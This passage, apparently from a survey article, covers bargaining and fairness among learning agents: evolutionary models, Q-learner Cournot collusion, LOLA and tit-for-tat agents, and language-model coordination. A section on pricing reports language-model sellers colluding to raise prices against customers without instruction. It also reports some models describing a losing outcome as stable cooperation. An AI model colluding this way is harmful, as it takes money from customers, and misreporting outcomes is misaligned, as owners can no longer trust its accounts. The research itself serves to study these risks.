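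The result for intentional deviations is hard to take as a forecast. The margin between 1.46 and 1.50 is narrow, and with 100 agents on each side, 71 on one side would have to hold out for (5, 60) at about the same time to overturn (12, 20). So large a share is more likely to hold out together in a small group, and Naidu and colleagues find that the smaller population gets the better deal when deviations are intentional.

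### When costly deviations are rarer

In the models so far, a deviation is equally likely however much payoff the agent loses by it. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, makes deviations rarer the more payoff the agent loses. If deviations are also intentional, the long-run custom is the egalitarian split. An agent who deviates from a custom gives up its current payoff, so the poorer side has less to lose and deviates more often. When there are many contracts and neighbouring ones differ only slightly, about half of either side must deviate before the other side switches. The custom's stability then depends mainly on how often each side deviates, so it is most stable when the poorer side gets as much as possible.

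This result depends on the scale of the payoffs, as the egalitarian standard does. If a programmer multiplies one side's payoffs by ten, that side deviates less often and the customary split shifts in the other side's favor. If costly deviations are rarer but agents may err in either direction, the population reaches a split that matches none of the familiar standards. A side can end up with less because its best possible payoff has risen.

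Hwang and colleagues also tested how people deviate from best replies. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played a contract game with five contracts for 200 rounds, without knowing the other group's payoffs. More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 were towards a contract at least as good for the player as the best reply, and players deviated more often when they had less to lose. Both patterns fit the assumptions behind the egalitarian result. But three sessions settled on the Nash contract, one on the Kalai-Smorodinsky contract and only one on the egalitarian contract. The researchers note that 200 rounds cannot show what happens in the long run, so their evidence for an egalitarian custom is the pattern of deviations rather than the contracts the sessions settled on.

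### Customs based on meaningless tags

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) adapted Young's model to ask whether identical agents could divide into an upper and a lower class. Each agent can demand 30, 50 or 70% of the pie. It remembers what its recent opponents demanded and usually plays the best reply to those demands, but sometimes picks a demand at random.

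The researchers then gave each agent a visible tag, dark or light, which had no effect on its payoffs or abilities. Agents kept separate memories of dark and light opponents, so they could treat the two groups differently. Each simulation had 50 agents of each type, with a memory of 20 opponents and an error rate of 0.2.

The outcome varied with the random starting memories. In one simulation, nearly all agents were demanding half after 150 rounds, whatever their opponent's tag. In another, after 225 rounds, agents with the same tag split evenly, but dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, and light agents asked for 30. A light agent that expects a demand of 70 does best by asking for 30, since it would get nothing if it asked for more.

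The equal custom is stochastically stable when memories are long and the population is much larger than the memory length, partly because the unequal custom is easier to break. A dark agent used to getting 70 switches to 50 once six of its 20 remembered light opponents have demanded 50, because demanding 70 would then earn an average of only 70 × 14/20 = 49. Under the equal custom, an agent has no reason to drop to 30 until eight of its 20 remembered opponents have demanded 70, when demanding 50 would earn an average of 50 × 12/20 = 30. Even six mistaken demands for 50 among 20 remembered deals are unusual, because at an error rate of 0.2 an agent makes any particular wrong demand only once in 15 deals on average.

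### How long unequal customs last

Axtell and colleagues do not report how long either custom lasts. They could not study how the unequal custom ends, because it very rarely ended, even with ten agents of each type, a memory of 10 and an error rate of 0.1. They did measure how long untagged agents took to escape from another bad state, in which some demand 70, others demand 30, and they waste about half of the pie.

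With ten agents and an error rate of 0.1, the switch from the wasteful state to equal splits took on the order of 1,000 rounds when the memory length was 10, and more than 100,000 when it was 13. With 100 agents, a memory length of 10 and an error rate of 0.2, the wasteful state lasted more than a billion rounds. Each agent makes about one deal per round, so at one deal a second, 100,000 rounds would take a little over a day and a billion would take almost 32 years. Software agents in a tiny market could therefore switch to equal splits, but in a larger market the first custom to form might last longer than the software is in use. Axtell and colleagues expect unequal customs to last longer than the wasteful state.

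### Do unequal customs arise by chance?

Later work gives stronger support to the claim that unequal customs persist than to the claim that they arise by chance. In *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues repeated the simulations with 100 agents and a memory of 20, and unequal customs never emerged. They checked with Axtell that they were using the same decision rule. Unequal customs did appear, but rarely, with 20 agents, a memory of 5 and an error rate of 0.05.

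The payoffs favour an equal custom from the start. If an agent remembers all three demands equally often, demanding 50 earns 33.3 on average, while demanding 30 earns 30 and demanding 70 earns 23.3. Poza and colleagues also tried a rule in which agents reply only to the most common demand in their memory. This rule removes the advantage of 50 when memories are random, and unequal customs emerged much more often under it.

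Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, changed how the agents learn. His agents keep a running score of what each demand has earned them and choose higher-scoring demands more often, much like the reward learners in the ultimatum game. When they strongly favour the higher scores, an unequal custom, once reached, does not eventually give way to an equal one. But such a custom arose only when one group's starting scores were biased towards high demands, which Weisbuch compares to wars and invasions that lead to lasting discrimination. For artificial agents, such a bias could come from the data or settings they start with.

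### Agents that look beyond past deals

None of these agents considers how its demand today will affect what others demand later. Young defends this assumption for large populations and slow change, where no individual can expect to have much influence. The assumption is harder to defend when the same few agents keep meeting, because one of them could gain by refusing bad deals until the others adjust.

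The Nash result may hold even when some agents are slightly more sophisticated. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) adds agents who think one step further than the rest. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) cites that work as evidence that the result survives small changes to the model.

Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations show that agents who adapt to each opponent can disrupt an equal split. The simulations used 100 agents who copied successful strategies and occasionally switched at random. When every strategy was a fixed demand, nearly all agents soon demanded half. The researchers then added a strategy that recognises an opponent's fixed demand and demands the rest. Over 50,000 rounds, the population repeatedly moved away from equal splits, and some deals failed.

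The payoffs suggest why. While everyone else demands half, the adaptable agents also get half, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they are common, an agent that always demands 90% gets it from each of them, and others copy it until agents making high demands start to meet each other and their demands add up to more than the total.

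## Pricing algorithms that divide joint profit without communicating

In the models so far, each player names an offer, a demand or a contract. Two firms that sell the same product can bargain without naming anything, because each firm's output affects the price that both receive. If both limit their output, the price stays high, and the firm that limits its output less takes more of the profit. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) had two Q-learners with different production costs play this game to see how they would divide the profit.

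### Output as a demand

Economists call this setting a Cournot duopoly. Each round, both firms choose a quantity at the same time, and the price is 91 minus the total quantity. In the first of seven versions, a unit costs either firm 19 to make. From each version to the next, one firm's cost falls by 3 and the other's rises by 3, so in the last version the costs are 1 and 37.

In the middle pair, the firms' costs are 10 and 28. In the competitive outcome, where each firm's quantity is the best reply to the other's, the efficient firm produces 33 and the higher-cost firm produces 15. The price is then 91 − 48 = 43, so they earn 33 × 33 = 1,089 and 15 × 15 = 225. Total output in the competitive outcome is 48 at all seven cost pairs.

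Joint profit is largest when the higher-cost firm shuts down, because moving a unit of its output to the efficient firm leaves the price unchanged and saves 28 − 10 = 18. Operating alone, the efficient firm would produce 40.5 units and earn 1,640. It could pay its rival 225 to stay closed and still keep 1,415, more than it earns under competition. But the firms cannot pay each other, so the higher-cost firm would earn nothing by shutting down and does better to keep producing.

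With steady outputs, both firms can gain only if both produce, which wastes some of the possible profit. Martin and colleagues draw the Pareto frontier for steady outputs only, although taking turns could earn the firms slightly more. If the efficient firm had the market to itself in three of every four rounds and its rival had it in the fourth, their profits would average 1,230 and 248, respectively.

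### Equal relative gains

The standard that Martin and colleagues favour is equal relative gains, in which each firm's profit is the same multiple of its disagreement profit. Suppose that disagreement means competition. The firms then earn 1,089k and 225k, and the aim is to make k as large as possible. A firm sells its profit divided by its margin, and at price p the two firms together sell 91 − p, so

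1,089k/(p − 10) + 225k/(p − 28) = 91 − p.

The best price is about 54, which gives k = 1.108. Each firm earns about 11% more than under competition, or 1,206 and 249.

Disagreement could also mean each firm's worst case, in which its rival produces 45 units, the most the game allows. The efficient firm could still earn 324 and the costlier firm 81. Equal relative gains from this starting point give the efficient firm a profit of 1,144 and the costlier firm 286, which are 5% and 27% more than they earn under competition.

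### What the learners settled on

Each learner chose among 16 quantities, from 0 to 45 in steps of 3, and remembered both firms' quantities from the previous round. The discount factor was 0.95 and the learning rate 0.15. The learners always chose at random at first, but the chance of a random choice fell to 1% after about 1.35 million rounds. A run counted as settled once neither learner had changed its preferred quantity in any state for 100,000 rounds. Martin and colleagues averaged the results of 1,000 runs for each cost pair.

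Total output was around 40, well below the competitive 48. With equal costs, the firms jointly earned about 1,275, compared with 1,152 under competition and a maximum of 1,296. The table compares eight predictions, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, which gives each firm the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The errors are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Martin and colleagues report across the seven cost pairs.

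| Prediction | Profits at costs of 10 and 28 | Error in joint profit | Error in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal relative gains, from worst case | 1,144 and 286 | 26 | 3.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from competition | 1,136 and 291 | 29 | 3.5 |
| Equal relative gains, from competition | 1,206 and 249 | 67 | 3.0 |
| Competition | 1,089 and 225 | 89 | 7.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from worst case | 863 and 454 | 201 | 5.8 |
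| Each firm alone half the time | 820 and 496 | 203 | 4.6 |
| Largest joint profit | 1,640 and 0 | 204 | 2.4 |
| Equal profits | 610 and 610 | 382 | 7.6 |

The two best predictions of joint profit are almost the same at this cost pair, so the results hardly distinguish between them. The prediction errors also measure only joint profit, not how the firms split it. The evidence on the split is a plot of each firm's average profit, which shows results on or near the frontier and close to the point where both firms make equal relative gains over the worst case. Because the frontier bends inwards, an average of different splits can look more efficient than the individual runs were, and some pairs may have settled far from the average.

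The firms produced more than these bargaining standards predict, but they lost little profit by doing so. If the firms with costs of 10 and 28 sold 40 units instead of 37 and kept the same ratio of profits, each would lose less than 1% of its profit. The change would affect customers much more than the firms.

Martin and colleagues say both firms earned significantly more than under competition at every cost pair. That can't be right at costs of 1 and 37, where joint profit was about 1,800, the same as under competition. If that outcome was on the frontier, the lower-cost firm earned about 1,720 instead of its competitive 1,764, and the higher-cost firm earned about 80 instead of 36.

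### Why memory matters

The quantities on the learners' grid that come closest to equal relative gains over competition are 27 for the efficient firm and 9 for the higher-cost firm, which bring profits of 1,215 and 243. Either firm could gain 81 by cheating for one round, the efficient firm by producing 36 and the higher-cost firm by producing 18. If both firms then played the competitive quantities for one round, the efficient firm would lose 126, worth about 120 when discounted to the time of cheating, so cheating would not pay. The higher-cost firm would lose only 18 in each round of competition, so the punishment would have to last six rounds to deter it.

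A learner with no memory of the last round cannot punish a rival for deviating. When Martin and colleagues removed the memory, profits fell to near the competitive level at every cost pair. With memory, in more than 60% of runs neither firm could have gained from a one-round deviation, although the efficient firm could have in about 15%. In the theoretical model of *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), the degree of collusion that firms come to expect likewise never falls as their memory gets longer. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, replicated the best-known simulations of Q-learners that set prices. After one firm deviated, the learners went through a price war and then returned to high prices.

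More exploration or a learning rate of 0.2 gave similar results. Costs mattered more. In a second series, the efficient firm's cost stayed at 19 while the other's rose to 37. Profits were again near the frontier, but the split moved away from equal relative gains when the costs were far apart. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution measured from competition now predicted joint profit best, with an error of 18, against 40 for equal relative gains measured from the worst case.

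People seem to find this kind of bargain harder. Fischer and Normann (2019), in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, found that players with unequal costs essentially played the competitive outcome when they could not communicate. When they could, the firms with higher costs gained at the expense of the efficient firms, and none of the bargaining standards predicted the results well.

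### Fair to whom?

Splitting profit so that both firms make equal relative gains favours the firm with the better fallback. In the worst-case version, where each firm's fallback is its profit if its rival floods the market, the efficient firm's fallback is four times its rival's, so it also earns four times as much under the split. Compared with competitive profits, the same split looks close to egalitarian, since the efficient firm gains 55 and the higher-cost firm 61. Whether the split favours the stronger firm or shares the gains evenly therefore depends on which outcome is treated as disagreement.

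The algorithms probably don't follow equal relative gains as a rule. If each firm also had to pay a rent of 50 per round, whatever it produced, the worst-case profits would be 274 and 31. Equal relative gains would then give the efficient firm almost nine times as much as its rival, before any further adjustment to the frontier. But the rent doesn't change which quantity is most profitable, so it shouldn't change how the algorithms divide the market.

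The firms' extra profit comes from customers, who have no say in the bargain. Economists measure customers' gain as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, which here is half the square of total output. When two firms with costs of 19 sell 40 units instead of 48, they jointly gain 128, while their customers lose 352. The outcome is near the Pareto frontier for the two firms but inefficient once customers are included.

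Customers can benefit when one firm exploits the other. Suppose two firms have costs of 10 and 28, and the efficient firm could commit to producing 45. Its rival's best reply would be 9, and they would earn 1,215 and 81 respectively. If they instead produced 27 and 9, the efficient firm would still earn 1,215, but its rival would earn 243. The rival would gain 162, while customers would lose 810 because total output would fall from 54 to 36.

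For the same reason, the finding that unequal firms may be more prone to collusion should be interpreted carefully. Martin and colleagues compare output with the level that would maximise joint profit, and by that measure the most unequal firms restrict output more. But total output rose as the gap between the firms' costs widened, while the competitive level stayed at 48, so customers lost less to collusion when the firms were more unequal.

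### When the firms use different algorithms

Both of these Q-learners had the same learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule, but competing firms would choose their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues simulated a million pairs of settings for two Q-learners that set prices, and counted the profits earned during learning. When each firm's settings were the best reply to the other's, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Every pair on the Pareto frontier had unequal settings, and the learner that adjusted slowly, explored little and discounted future profits more heavily earned more. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires the designers to coordinate their settings.

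*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) lets firms choose among trained policies and rules for updating them during play. With equal costs, every type of algorithm tested had at least one equilibrium with collusion. With unequal costs, letting each firm choose its own strategy greatly reduced collusion among Q-learners. This is a reason to doubt that the splits in the Cournot study would hold if each firm picked its own algorithm. Luo and colleagues also found that Q-learners trained separately and then paired without further learning could earn less than they would under competition.

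Mixing different kinds of algorithm often ends collusion. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit each chosen price brings. Prices stayed high when a few sellers all used the same version of one such algorithm, but quickly fell to the competitive level when sellers used different ones. Updating prices at different times can also make it harder to coordinate on high prices, as *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found for Q-learners without memory.

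Language models also collude without being told to. In Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two copies of a language model instructed to value future profits set prices 22% above the competitive level. The researchers then changed one of the two sellers:

| Change to one seller | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
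| Cannot see the rival's past prices | 7% |
| Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Smaller language model | 21% |

The pairs with a Q-learner never reached stable collusion within 1,000 rounds. When only one seller could see its rival's prices, that seller tried a higher price, got no response and then undercut the other. In one typical run, it charged $1.55 while its rival charged $1.60. Private information gave one side an advantage but left less profit to divide. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found a smaller effect among Q-learners, which earned 4.2% less when only one of them could see changes in demand.

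In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) study language models running firms that choose quantities. The models restricted output until prices reached as much as twice the competitive level. Prices returned to the competitive level when only the few largest firms were required to play best replies. The remaining language models adapted to these firms without being told about the change.

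Using different language models is a less reliable safeguard. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the possible gain from collusion, more than four sellers using either model alone. Markets with one seller of each model averaged 2%. Lee made so many comparisons that most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance, but the division of profit within mixed markets was more consistent.

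In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price high but earned less than DeepSeek. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, which gave DeepSeek 87% of a seller's possible gain and Gemini 59%. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers cut their prices in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, so DeepSeek could keep its advantage.

In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, all four firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the 2.05 that would have maximised their joint profit. Each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the models' output described the situation as stable cooperation.

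## Separately trained agents with different standards of fairness

The two Q-learners in the Cournot study had more than a million rounds to adapt to each other before Martin and colleagues measured how they divided the profit. Agents that act for different owners may not get that chance, because each company trains its own negotiating system and the two systems first meet when real money is at stake.

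Stastny and colleagues gave the first clear statement of what can go wrong in a March 2021 note for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI systems. They developed it further in a paper that November. Earlier researchers had trained neural networks to negotiate, but tested each one only with the partners it had trained with (self-play). In the note, Stastny and colleagues added cross-play, in which an agent meets a partner from a separate training run.

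### Which games leave room for disagreement

The November paper distinguishes several kinds of game in which cooperation pays.

| Type of game | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Two players each get 1 if they make the same choice, whichever it is | They have to match, but neither minds how |
| Social dilemma with one cooperative outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player is tempted to cheat |
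| Symmetric bargaining problem | Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (3, 2) or (2, 3) | They prefer different concerts, but every impartial standard accepts a fair coin toss |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2) | Impartial standards recommend different outcomes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate lose 1 each and two who defect lose 2 each. A player who defects alone loses nothing, while the other loses 3. Both players are tempted to defect, but they agree on what cooperation would look like. Some games belong to two types at once because they both tempt the players to defect and offer several ways to cooperate. A bargaining problem is symmetric if every available pair of payoffs is also available with the players swapped.

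Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when owners separately train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. This can happen even when both owners sincerely want a fair outcome. If one owner trains player 1 to maximise the total payoff in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and the other trains player 2 to maximise the smaller payoff, player 1 will choose B and player 2 will choose S. Both players then get nothing, even though both standards are impartial.

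The paper suggests that the gap between the highest possible total and the highest possible minimum could indicate how much room a game leaves for disagreement, but this measure is unreliable. The gap is 5 − 2 = 3 in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, but it is also 6 − 3 = 3 in a game whose only efficient outcome gives both players 3. A more informative measure would be how much each player loses by accepting the other's standard. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 would get 2 instead of 4, and player 2 would get 1 instead of 2.

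### How a LOLA agent learns

Stastny and colleagues tested two training methods known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas. One was LOLA, which takes the other player's learning into account. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues compare LOLA with a naive learner, which treats the other player's policy as fixed and changes its own policy in the direction that raises its payoff.

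Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V1 and V2 their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the effect of a small change in θ1, and ∇₂ for the effect of a small change in θ2. A LOLA player 1 updates its policy as follows:

1. It assumes that player 2 is a naive learner, whose next step will be η∇₂V2.
2. It estimates its own payoff after that step.
3. It changes θ1 to raise this estimate, taking into account that θ1 also affects which way player 2 will step.

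The resulting rule is

θ1 ← θ1 + δ∇₁V1 + δη(∇₂V1)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V2,

where δ and η set the size of the steps. The term δ∇₁V1 is the naive learner's update. In the last term, ∇₂V1 measures how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V2 measures how player 1 can alter the direction in which player 2 learns. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that teach player 2 to do what suits player 1.

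A single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky shows what this does in a bargaining problem. Suppose each policy is a probability of choosing B, and both start at ½. As in the first section, naive learners drift towards different concerts, player 1 with a pull of 1 towards B and player 2 with a pull of 0.5 towards S. For a LOLA player 1, ∇₂V1 is also 1 and ∇₁∇₂V2 is 3, so with η = 1 its pull grows to 1 + 3 = 4. The same calculation raises player 2's pull to 3.5. Each player pushes harder for its favourite because it expects the other to give way. If they could adjust only these two probabilities, player 1 would end up always choosing B and player 2 always choosing S, and they would stay there.

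LOLA does better in repeated games, where a policy can respond to the last round. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. But the method depends on strong assumptions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that LOLA has to know the other player's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect on its next update. When two LOLA learners train together, each also wrongly assumes that the other is naive.

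### Tit-for-tat built on a standard of fairness

The other method adapts tit-for-tat to games that have no single move called "cooperate". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, call it approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works like this:

1. Two copies of the agent train together to maximise the sum of their rewards, which produces a cooperative policy.
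2. Two copies train to maximise their own rewards, which produces a punishing policy.
3. In actual play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each move by its partner, it estimates how much more the partner gained than it would have from the move that the cooperative policy prescribes, and adds the difference to a running total.
4. If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishing policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then returns to cooperation.

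Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies divide the gains the same way. They noted that without this assumption the agents would also have to decide how to split the gains, and they left that problem to others. They suggested, however, that a designer could replace the sum of rewards in step 1 with another objective.

Stastny and colleagues did so, allowing any welfare function in step 1. They also made the punishment harsher by training the punishing policy to minimise the other player's reward. Their experiments used the utilitarian standard and an inequity-averse one, which is the total reward minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, always choosing B gives a total of 5 and a gap of 3, while always choosing S gives a total of 4 and no gap. S therefore scores higher on the inequity-averse standard if the penalty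 is more than a third of a point for each point of gap. The researchers say they chose these two standards mainly because ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise them.

### What happened when the agents met

The March note reports average payoffs per round in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, from 40 training runs of each kind. The LOLA policies could respond only to the previous round.

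| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | (2.69, 1.34) | (1.30, 0.70) |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | none | (0, 0) |

In self-play, nearly all the LOLA pairs ended up close to the Pareto frontier, at about (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), having learned respectively to choose B every time, alternate, or choose S every time. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the total payoff halved. These pairs did slightly worse than two players who each tossed their own coin in every round, who would have averaged 1.5 and 0.75. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the agents punish departures from the routine they learned, so two agents with different routines punish each other.

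The researchers matched each LOLA run to a standard of fairness afterwards, based on its outcome; they hadn't given the agents one. Two owners with the same software and the same idea of fairness could therefore still end up with agents that follow different standards. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of self-play, which produces arbitrary conventions that unfamiliar partners don't share.

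The tit-for-tat agents provide a cleaner test of normative disagreement because the researchers chose their standards. Pairs that shared a standard did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, while pairs with different standards never attended the same concert. The players in these mismatched pairs weren't punishing each other, because neither saw the other gain by deviating. When a utilitarian player 1 sees player 2 choose S instead of B, it calculates that player 2 got 0 instead of 1, so it keeps choosing B. Player 2 likewise sees that player 1 got 0 instead of 2, so it keeps choosing S.

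The payoffs were also (0, 0) when the standards were the other way round. An inequity-averse player 1 then insists on S and a utilitarian player 2 insists on B. Selfishness cannot explain this failure, because each player would earn twice as much at the concert the other insists on.

Neither player can gain by holding out in this way if each standard's outcome is an equilibrium, as an appendix to the November paper argues. Suppose player 1 follows the utilitarian routine and player 2 the egalitarian one. Player 1 can get at most 2, its payoff when both follow the egalitarian routine. If it could get more, it would have a reason to abandon that routine even when both were following it, so the routine would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can get at most 1, its payoff when both follow the utilitarian routine. Each would therefore do at least as well by accepting the other's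 standard.

This problem did not arise in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where LOLA agents from separate runs all cooperated with each other because their training had led them to the same cooperative outcome. A researcher who tested only on social dilemmas would have concluded that both methods work well with unfamiliar partners.

The near-perfect results for agents with the same standard may somewhat overstate how well such agents do together. In the November paper, Stastny and colleagues say that training on the utilitarian standard sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome, and that they discarded those policies. An owner who didn't check for this could deploy an agent that follows a different standard from the one intended.

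### When another standard looks like cheating

In Bach or Stravinsky, nobody gains by failing to match, so the agents never mistake disagreement for cheating. The November paper adds a game in which they can make that mistake, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. A red and a blue player move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them than to the other. Each Disagreement coin is red or blue, and only the player of that colour can collect it.

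The players' total payoff is highest if they always go for the Cooperation coin. A standard that also values equality lets the player who benefits less occasionally take a Disagreement coin. A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent treats that coin as an illicit gain and starts to punish its partner. It can do this by standing still, because the partner cannot collect a Cooperation coin alone.

To compare results across games, the researchers used a score that is 0 when cooperation fails and 1 when the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the standards in the experiment. Two utilitarian agents from separate runs scored 0.82, and two inequity-averse agents scored 0.95. Pairs with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard.

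The roles probably explain the difference. If the utilitarian agent benefits more from Cooperation coins, its inequity-averse partner takes extra coins and the utilitarian agent punishes it. If the roles are reversed, the partner's standard entitles the utilitarian agent to extra coins, but the utilitarian agent doesn't take them. Neither agent detects any cheating, and the pair cooperates on terms that favour the inequity-averse agent. Different standards are therefore dangerous mainly when an agent takes something that its partner's standard doesn't allow.

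The Coin Game results for LOLA are less informative about normative disagreement. Most of the policies were close to egalitarian, and the researchers labelled those slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for the comparison. Pairing agents with different labels did little extra damage. The researchers also dropped runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

### Hidden rewards, larger games and further learning

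These experiments simplify real negotiations in ways that could make failure more or less likely. Each agent knew the other's rewards. The tit-for-tat agents need this knowledge even after training, because they calculate how much a partner gained from a move. In real negotiations, the agents' owners often have reasons to hide or misstate what a deal is worth to them. An agent that misjudged its partner's payoffs could wrongly conclude that the partner was cheating, even if both followed the same standard. Stastny and colleagues add that agents may disagree about facts, and that a shared welfare function would not settle those disagreements.

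The size of the game matters too. Bach or Stravinsky has only two ways to agree, and the players lose everything if they fail to match. In many real bargains, players lose less when they narrowly fail to agree. For example, if the Cournot firms have costs of 10 and 28, the efficient firm might produce 27, in line with equal relative gains over competition, while its rival produces 17.5, in line with the Kalai-Smorodinsky split measured from the worst case. They would earn about 986 and 324, a total close to what they earn under competition. They would lose the gains from collusion but keep the rest of their profit. However, larger games also offer more routines for separately trained agents to learn, and so more ways for those agents to be incompatible.

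The policies were also frozen after training. The simple Q-learner in the first section gave way after 14 rounds of getting nothing, and a tit-for-tat agent that kept learning might have done the same. This would end the deadlock but favour whichever agent is slower to adjust.

Further learning does not always end a deadlock, though. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between LOLA and some of its successors, most of which kept adapting over 50 matches of 20 rounds. One game was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, each gets 0.

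Two of the successors, M-FOS and SHAPER, drove straight on. The researchers' own learner, DUOS, did not yield to them, so most games ended in crashes. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained only against naive learners and mainly learned to exploit them. Like the LOLA players in the one-round example, they had learned to act as though the other side would give way.

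DUOS spent 40% of its training with copies of itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end, and agents from separate training runs followed a similar course. This supports the 2021 finding that separate training does little harm when there is one obvious way to cooperate. The result doesn't show whether DUOS agents could agree on a split in an asymmetric game.

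### Language models from different companies

Language models may cooperate better with unfamiliar partners than older reinforcement learners did, because they learned from much of the same text and so may share conventions that nobody deliberately taught them. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives some early evidence from Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and up to four copies of o4-mini scored between all-Grok and all-o4-mini teams. Older reinforcement learners usually did far worse with unfamiliar partners than with their own copies.

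In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested different models together in a bargaining game where, unlike in Hanabi, the players prefer different outcomes. Four open-weight models played 50 rounds of the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, with the choices renamed Opera and Football. If both players chose Opera, the payoffs were 2 for player A and 1 for player B. If both chose Football, the payoffs were reversed. When the models had to answer with a single word, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model was player A.

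These pairs avoided deadlock by settling on an unfair split. Taking turns would have given each player 1.5 per round, but player B accepted about 1, even though its prompt showed that Football would give it more. The prompts listed Opera first, so the models may have been following the word order rather than deferring to player A. Either way, the split depended on an arbitrary detail of the set-up, and an owner who could choose that detail would have an advantage even without a better negotiator.

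The shared habit also weakened when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, and player B began to press for Football. With this prompt, three of the four models moved further from equilibrium play when paired with copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in single-round games without communication. The copies coordinated well in most two-player games, but several open-weight models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark when the players had to match each other's choices but preferred different outcomes.

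A more obvious cue can help agents agree on a split. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players sit at different positions on a board and each assign every disk on it to one of the two players. If both assign a disk worth 10 to the same player, that player gets 10. If they disagree, both lose 2. Any division the players agree on is an equilibrium, but giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious solution.

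The researchers paired OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss with recorded choices by university students. With the standard prompt, the larger version averaged 28.5 points and the students 32.0, similar to the results of a program that always gives disks to the nearer player. With a prompt that encouraged greed, the model's average fell to 27.3. The smaller version also averaged 28.5 with the standard prompt, but the students paired with it averaged only 18.8, so an owner who looked only at their own agent's score could not have told the two versions apart.

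Different models can also follow incompatible conventions in a game where their interests are identical. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues describe a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can use a lamp to signal to the other, who guesses which animal it is. Both players gain 10 if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can instead remove a wall so that the other sees the animal, and both then get a safe 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the lit lamp to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each called its own reading the usual or natural one.

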